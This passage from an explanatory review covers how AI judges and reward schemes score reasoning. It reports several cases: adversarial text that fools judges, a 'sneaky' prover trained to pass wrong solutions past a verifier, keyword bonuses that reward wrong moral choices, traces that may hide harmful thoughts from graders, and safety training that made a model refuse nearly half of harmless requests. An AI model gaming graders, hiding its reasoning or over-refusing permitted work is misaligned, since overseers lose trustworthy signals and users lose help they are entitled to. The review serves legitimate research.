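Ordinary preference training made the explanations less honest. The remedy reversed most or all of this effect for professions, but less than half for the mathematics book. It lowered the rate in 14 of 16 comparisons. The method works only for an influence that the developer already suspects and can remove from the prompt. For example, the developer of an insurance model could change the size of a claim while keeping it above the policy's minimum, but would first have to think of testing the amount.

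### Repairing the judge

The most direct way to fix a judge is to find its weaknesses and train them away. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers searched for short pieces of text that fooled judges, then fine-tuned the judges to reject them. The average number of false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and they no longer caused training to collapse. A new search still found text that fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time.

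Occasional access to a perfect grader also helps. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker every ten steps was enough to delay learning that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing collapse required using it every two steps. Few developers who need a model judge could use a perfect checker that often.

Other repairs try to improve how the judge reasons. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) found that judges apply a rule more leniently when it appears among many others. In one case, a user asked about giving melatonin to a 10-year-old, and an assistant suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule about regulated advice, but none when given the whole set of rules. With two rules, judges' verdicts on the rules together disagreed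 with their verdicts on each rule separately in roughly 10% to 30% of cases, depending on the judge. With all 57 rules, they disagreed in 40% to 80% of cases.

Liao and colleagues used GRPO to reward a 31-billion-parameter Gemma judge when its verdict on a whole set of rules matched its earlier verdicts on the separate rules. Disagreement fell from 70.9% to 37.5% of cases. The judge changed only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, so it mostly became stricter when judging the whole set. Rewriting the rules to state which ones take priority also helped.

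Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. If a judge wrongly reports a violation of each rule 1% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, then 57 separate checks will reject 44% of acceptable responses. When the judge checks all the rules at once, its more lenient verdict may sometimes be the right one. Liao and colleagues did not test whether training with a more consistent judge produces better models.

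*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses judges that rely too heavily on their sources. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with supporting documents, not whether a trace reflects what led to the answer. For example, if a document says that the novel *1984* was published in 1949, an answer that Orwell wrote it in 1949 seems to fit but is wrong, because he wrote it in 1948. For each sentence of an answer, the grader decides whether the sentence agrees with the documents, reasons about what that implies, and then decides whether the sentence is true.

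This order helped a little. The grader's F1 score for finding false sentences was 0.338, or 0.345 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.319 for an ordinary step scorer. All of these scores are low, partly because only 13% of the sentences were false. When the grader was used as a training reward, the number of hard questions answered fully correctly rose from 48 to 50 out of 94. It rose to 59 when the grader was combined with a second reward model for usefulness, but the usefulness model alone had already raised it to 53.

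### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Instead of improving the judge, a developer can train the model to write solutions that are easier to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. Training runs in rounds:

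1. The verifier learns from solutions already marked right or wrong by their final answers.
2. The prover gets one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong ones that do.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Human contractors with little time to check each solution also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately and quickly in later rounds. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only right answers, the solutions became harder for people to check and eventually almost unreadable.

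The game worked when training the verifier took between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computation used to train the prover. It became unstable when the verifier was much smaller than that, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they may also have chosen poor settings for those runs.

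Training the prover to write clear solutions made it less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only on right answers. To avoid this, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, split the work between two models. A solver learns only to get right answers, and a translator learns to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check. The solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3%. That low figure may be partly because the prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

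Another approach checks answers as a model gives them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes self-proving models, which must convince a fixed, hand-written verifier of each answer through a series of exchanges. The verifier in both prover-verifier experiments instead learned from final answers, so a convincing solution with a false step could still earn full reward.

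## Judging reasons where there is no answer key

Suppose an insurance customer files a claim late, on day 33, because she spent a month in hospital, and the policy lets the insurer accept late claims "for good cause". One careful person might pay the claim and another might refuse it, so a grader can't use an answer key to tell good responses from bad ones. The grader can still check whether the reasons are true and whether the decision follows from them. It must also judge whether the response covers everything relevant, such as the hospital stay and fairness to other late customers, and gives each a sensible weight. The score therefore depends more on the reasons, even though the grader has less to check them against.

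American law treats decisions with one right answer differently from decisions that involve discretion. An appeals court will normally uphold a lower court's correct judgment even if the judge gave a wrong reason for it. But in SEC v. Chenery (1943), the Supreme Court held that a court may uphold a government agency's discretionary decision only on the grounds the agency gave. When several outcomes are open, a court can't assume the agency would have reached the same decision for better reasons.

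### Criteria written by moral philosophers

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to score moral reasoning without deciding which conclusion is right. They collected 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made out of kindness. In others, the AI must act. For example, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

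Fifty-three people with doctorates or professional experience related to moral philosophy wrote the criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma and 23,018 in all. A second expert reviewed each list. Each criterion covers a single point and has a weight, from +1 to +3 if good reasoning should include that point and from −1 to −3 if it should not. The experts also sorted the criteria into five groups: identifying what is relevant, reasoning clearly, weighing considerations against each other, helping the person to act, and avoiding harmful advice.

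A model judge, GPT-oss-120b, reads the trace and marks which criteria it meets. A trace that includes everything it should and nothing it shouldn't scores 100%, and the reverse scores 0%. For the late insurance claim, the list might give +3 for considering the hospital stay, +2 for fairness to other customers, +1 for explaining how to appeal, and −3 for inventing a policy condition. A trace that covers the first two points but leaves out the appeal earns 5 points, plus 3 for inventing nothing. That is 8 of 9 points, or 89%, whether or not it decides to pay the claim.

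To check that the criteria don't favour one side, Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two groups of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference well within chance. This result is weaker evidence of neutrality than it appears, because the researchers had assigned the first group's conclusions at random. Even if every list of criteria favoured one side, that side would have appeared about equally often in both groups. The gap between the two arguments' scores within each dilemma would be more informative. The experts' best arguments also earned only about half of the maximum, probably because a list of 20 or more criteria covers more than a good 500-word argument contains.

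### Whether skill at mathematics carries over

Chiu and colleagues scored the traces of 14 reasoning models from 2025. The table shows the share of criteria that each of five models satisfied, and the average for all 14.

| Model | Identifying | Clear | Weighing | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0% | 71.0% | 64.7% | 63.1% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May update) | 63.6% | 63.6% | 57.4% | 56.6% | 82.5% |
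| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 59.6% | 51.5% | 67.6% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% | 48.4% | 43.3% | 32.3% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% | 33.6% | 26.9% | 29.4% | 79.7% |
| All 14 models | 52.7% | 53.6% | 47.9% | 50.1% | 81.1% |

The models avoided harmful advice much more reliably than they weighed considerations against each other. Part of this gap may come from the criteria, since a model can avoid giving harmful advice by giving hardly any advice. Claude scored low for helpfulness because it often planned a balanced analysis or a "nuanced compromise" in its traces without working out what the person could do.

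Scores on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and user preference barely correlated with these results, with coefficients between −0.25 and 0.22. Chiu and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can't predict moral reasoning. With only 14 models, though, a measured correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value from about −0.35 to 0.67. The researchers could read only summaries of the closed models' traces, so those models' scores also depend on how much the company reveals. The study doesn't support the assumption that training on mathematics improves moral reasoning, but it doesn't rule it out.

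Length affects the scores too. Within several model families, a smaller model beat the largest one, possibly because it wrote out more of its reasoning and so met more criteria. When Chiu and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of five families. That adjustment is severe, because a trace twice as long needs twice the score to come out equal. A developer who used these criteria as a training reward would have to choose between encouraging padding and encouraging traces that are too short. Developers who use rubric rewards in mathematics face the same choice, but they can at least check the answer to see whether the longer reasoning helped.

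### A reward for the right words

Another way to make up for the missing answer key is to choose an ethical theory and use its verdicts instead. An and Du (2026) did this in *MoralReason* with utilitarianism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties; and virtue ethics, which judges them by what a person of good character would do. They took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 then reasoned through every dilemma under each theory and chose an action. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but will soon be able to. Claude chose to kill him under utilitarianism and to spare him under the other two theories.

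Those labels are one model's reading of each theory. Many utilitarians would count the long-term harm of an army that kills the wounded and might reach the opposite verdict.

An and Du trained a separate model for each theory with GRPO. A response earns 3 points if its action matches the theory, loses 1 if it doesn't, and loses 3 if a program can't extract an action from it. Each keyword associated with the theory adds 0.3, up to 2 points, so seven keywords reach the cap.

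| Chosen action | No keywords | Seven or more keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the theory | 3 | 5 |
| Goes against the theory | −1 | 1 |
| Unclear | −3 | −1 |

A response with the right words and the wrong action can therefore earn +1. An and Du argue that the cap prevents superficial alignment because the right action always earns more than the wrong one, whatever the wording. But GRPO compares each response with its group's average. Suppose the model writes four responses, the number An and Du used. One takes the right action without keywords, one takes the wrong action with all the keywords, and two take the wrong action without keywords. Their rewards are 3, 1, −1 and −1, and their advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. The second response has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely despite its wrong action. If all four take the wrong action and only one has the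 keywords, that response's advantage is +1.73.

Keywords show little more than what a text is about. A sentence that dismisses the consequences of an action still contains the word "consequences", and a trace could get the whole bonus by listing the terms in any order. An and Du added the bonus partly because rewards can be too rare early in training, but with two possible actions, a random guess is right about half the time. They accept that keywords may miss moral nuance and suggest replacing them with learned graders.

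The models learned to choose differently. An and Du tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 new dilemmas, using prompts that named no theory, and gave each of the three theories a share of a score that adds up to 1. Utilitarian training raised that theory's share from 0.207 to 0.964, and deontological training raised its share from 0.207 to 0.657. The share for virtue ethics started at 0.586 and only declined. Both gains are probably somewhat too high, because they are the best results from any point in training, chosen using the test dilemmas themselves. The score counts only actions, so the results don't show that the reasoning improved. They also don't show whether the keyword bonus contributed anything, because there was no comparison run without the keywords.

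### Telling the agent which reason it missed

A model can learn from a numerical score that its decision was bad, but not why. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) proposes feedback that names the moral reason an agent overlooked. Her agent delivers packages in a simulated world and must cross a narrow bridge, where it may knock people into the river. Other people sometimes fall in by accident.

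The agent keeps an explicit list of rules that link facts to obligations. If it passes a drowning person and carries on with its delivery, a moral judge tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue. The agent adds a corresponding rule and applies it whenever the same fact recurs. It can also learn which rule takes priority when it can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone else off the bridge. Separate components then make the agent act on the obligation it has derived.

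Unlike a keyword bonus, this feedback has moral content, and people can read and dispute the resulting rules. But it is much harder to apply to a language model. Dargasz's agent recognizes a few predefined facts and stores its reasons as a list of separate rules, while a language model has no such list to edit. The judge in the experiments was a rule-based program that already contained the right reasons. In practice, Dargasz would give this role to a group such as the system's stakeholders, who would first have to agree on those reasons.

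### Right diagnoses with faulty reasoning

Medical exam questions have an answer key, but a doctor often faces a patient with several possible diagnoses and no list of options. Developers mostly train models on the exam questions because a program can check the answers.

In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe how a model can be rewarded for flawed reasoning. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on structured clinical reasoning, then ran GRPO on multiple-choice questions. The reward covered the answer, format, length and repetition, but not whether the medical reasoning was sound. They observed that the answers to hard medical problems are often easy to guess once the options are listed, so the model could choose the right letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. The length reward may have made this worse because it gave a higher reward to shorter responses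 when the answer was right, so a brief lucky guess could score higher than a careful derivation.

Adly and colleagues don't report how often this happened in their own model. They write that medical professionals consistently rate AI reasoning well below the accuracy of its answers, and cite a study in which accuracy on part of the US medical licensing exam fell from 62.3% to 51.9% when explanations were required. The published version of that study, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* by Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), has different figures, and those figures measure the accuracy of answers, not the quality of reasoning. The table leaves out responses too vague for the physicians to mark.

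| Exam | Accuracy with the answer alone | Accuracy when justifying every option |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 55.8% | 64.5% |
| Step 2CK | 59.1% | 52.4% |
| Step 3 | 61.3% | 65.2% |

Accuracy fell on one exam and rose on the other two. Adly and colleagues cite the 2022 preprint, which may have had different numbers, but the published results don't support their claim. When physicians assessed the explanations, they found that 94.6% agreed with the answer. Agreement shows that an explanation supports the answer, but it doesn't establish that the explanation is medically sound.

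Another study they cite provides better evidence. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model described the image, recalled relevant knowledge, and reasoned to an answer. It chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians who couldn't look anything up and 95.2% for physicians who could.

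The physicians then checked GPT-4V's reasoning against the journal's explanations. In 35.5% of the correct answers, they found at least one flaw in how it read the image, recalled medical knowledge or reasoned. Errors in reading the image were the most common (27.2%), followed by errors in reasoning (12.4%) and recalled knowledge (8.9%). In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to identify that two lesions shown from different angles had the same cause. In another it gave no sound reason for excluding a similar eye condition, much as an insurance response might approve a claim without mentioning the deadline.

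Jin and colleagues had one physician grade each question and a second physician also grade 34 of them. The two graders' agreement was moderate for the image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and better for the reasoning (0.70). In specialties where the physicians answered more questions correctly themselves, they also tended to find more flaws. The 35.5% therefore depends on who did the grading, and more skilled graders might have found more. GPT-4V is also an old model, so the figure is weak evidence of current error rates. Still, the grading shows that doctors can disagree about the reasons for a diagnosis even when the diagnosis is settled.

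### Reasons for helping or refusing

Safety training raises a similar problem, because a model has to decide which requests to refuse, and many are borderline. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024, gives the grader a written policy to judge by. In the first of two training stages, a model answers sensitive requests with the relevant rules in its prompt, and the grader, given the rules, the trace and the answer, selects the good examples. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules itself. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the grader still gets the rules and the answer, but OpenAI withholds the trace to avoid teaching the model to write deceptive reasoning.

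This only partly follows the policy against scoring traces. The second stage puts no direct pressure on the trace, but the first stage trains the model to imitate traces that a grader approved.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, score the trace throughout. Their method adds up four marks from GPT-4o, each between 0 and 1, for recognizing the risk in the trace, avoiding harmful content, keeping the trace and answer consistent, and being useful. The mark for consistency has three parts:

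- up to 0.4 if the answer follows from the trace,
- up to 0.3 if the answer brings in no facts or reasons that the trace lacks, and
- up to 0.3 if the choice to help or refuse matches the trace's judgment of the risk.

Suppose a user asks for an email that will trick people into revealing their bank details. The table applies the rubric to four invented responses.

| Trace | Answer | Follows | Nothing new | Same choice | Total |
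|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes fraud, decides to refuse | Refuses for that reason | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Recognizes fraud, decides to refuse | Refuses, mainly for a reason not in the trace | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Recognizes fraud, decides to refuse | Writes the email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judges the request harmless | Writes the email | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The last response gets full marks because the grader sees only the trace and the answer for this mark, not the request, so the penalty has to come from the other marks. The instructions also require the answer to be the "sole product" of the trace, which no grader can establish by reading them.

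The consistency mark seems to matter in training. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 78.0 to 47.9 on a test of both the safety of answers and the recognition of risks in the trace. Leaving out the mark for recognizing risk or for avoiding harmful content had a similar effect, so the method appears to need all three. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 91% of the consistency judgments.

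A model can also score well on safety by refusing too much. The original model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. After safety training it refused 47.7%, which Sun and colleagues reduced to 22.3% by including harmless requests in the training. A reward focused on recognizing danger can evidently teach a model to treat harmless requests as dangerous, and its traces would then contain consistent reasons for unnecessary refusals.

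Sun and colleagues also ran their 7-billion-parameter model on *MoReBench*, where it scored 74.6. Models trained with two other safety methods scored 69.2 and 62.0. They don't give a score for the original model, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to their training. The main concern about scoring the trace is that it may become less useful for catching misbehaviour, and they don't report whether this happened. Their grader marks a trace down even for speculation about harmful methods, so a model might learn to leave such thoughts out of its trace while still having them.

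### One theory, several, or the argument alone

Choosing what to reward is partly a dispute about ethics. Rewarding a single theory gives the clearest training signal, and anyone who knows the theory can roughly predict what the model will do. But someone has to choose the theory, and the model will follow it even when it leads to conclusions that most people reject. After An and Du's utilitarian training, the combined share of the other two theories was below 4%. Such heavy reliance on one theory may suit research on how training changes moral choices, but it would be hard to defend in a model that advises the public.

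Rewarding reasoning from several moral theories avoids having to choose one. Chiu and colleagues favour this pluralistic approach. They also used 150 dilemmas to test whether models could reason within each of five theories when told to. Average scores were 65.9% for Kantian deontology and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but only 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% for contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. A user who asks for an unusual theory may therefore get weaker reasoning. When theories conflict, whoever designs the reward must also decide how to weight them. If responses earn credit just for covering each theory, the safest response is to survey them all without committing to an answer.

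The third option is to reward the quality of the argument and leave the conclusion open. This fits the late insurance claim well, because there could be good or bad reasons for either decision. But a capable model can argue well for something terrible. Howe and Carroll's models reinterpreted their written principles to justify what they already tended to do, and a cheap judge model sometimes accepted their reasoning. *MoReBench* includes criteria against illegal or harmful advice, so even its approach puts some limits on the conclusion.

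Judging only the argument isn't neutral either, because experts' own values affect what they consider relevant. More than four fifths of the *MoReBench* experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and a group from elsewhere might give more weight to family duties or religious law. Dargasz argues that reinforcement learning as a whole isn't neutral, because a reward that puts a number on each outcome already leans towards judging actions by their consequences.

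For most practical decisions, the most defensible approach is probably to set firm limits on a few harmful conclusions and score the argument within them. But *MoReBench* is a test, and neither An and Du nor Sun and colleagues compared this approach with the alternatives in training. Developers can still require a model to apply its own reasons consistently without settling the dispute. If it accepts the late claim because the customer was in hospital, it should also accept one from a ruder customer in the same position, but not one from a customer who simply forgot. These comparisons don't require an answer key for any single case, although someone still has to decide which differences should matter.
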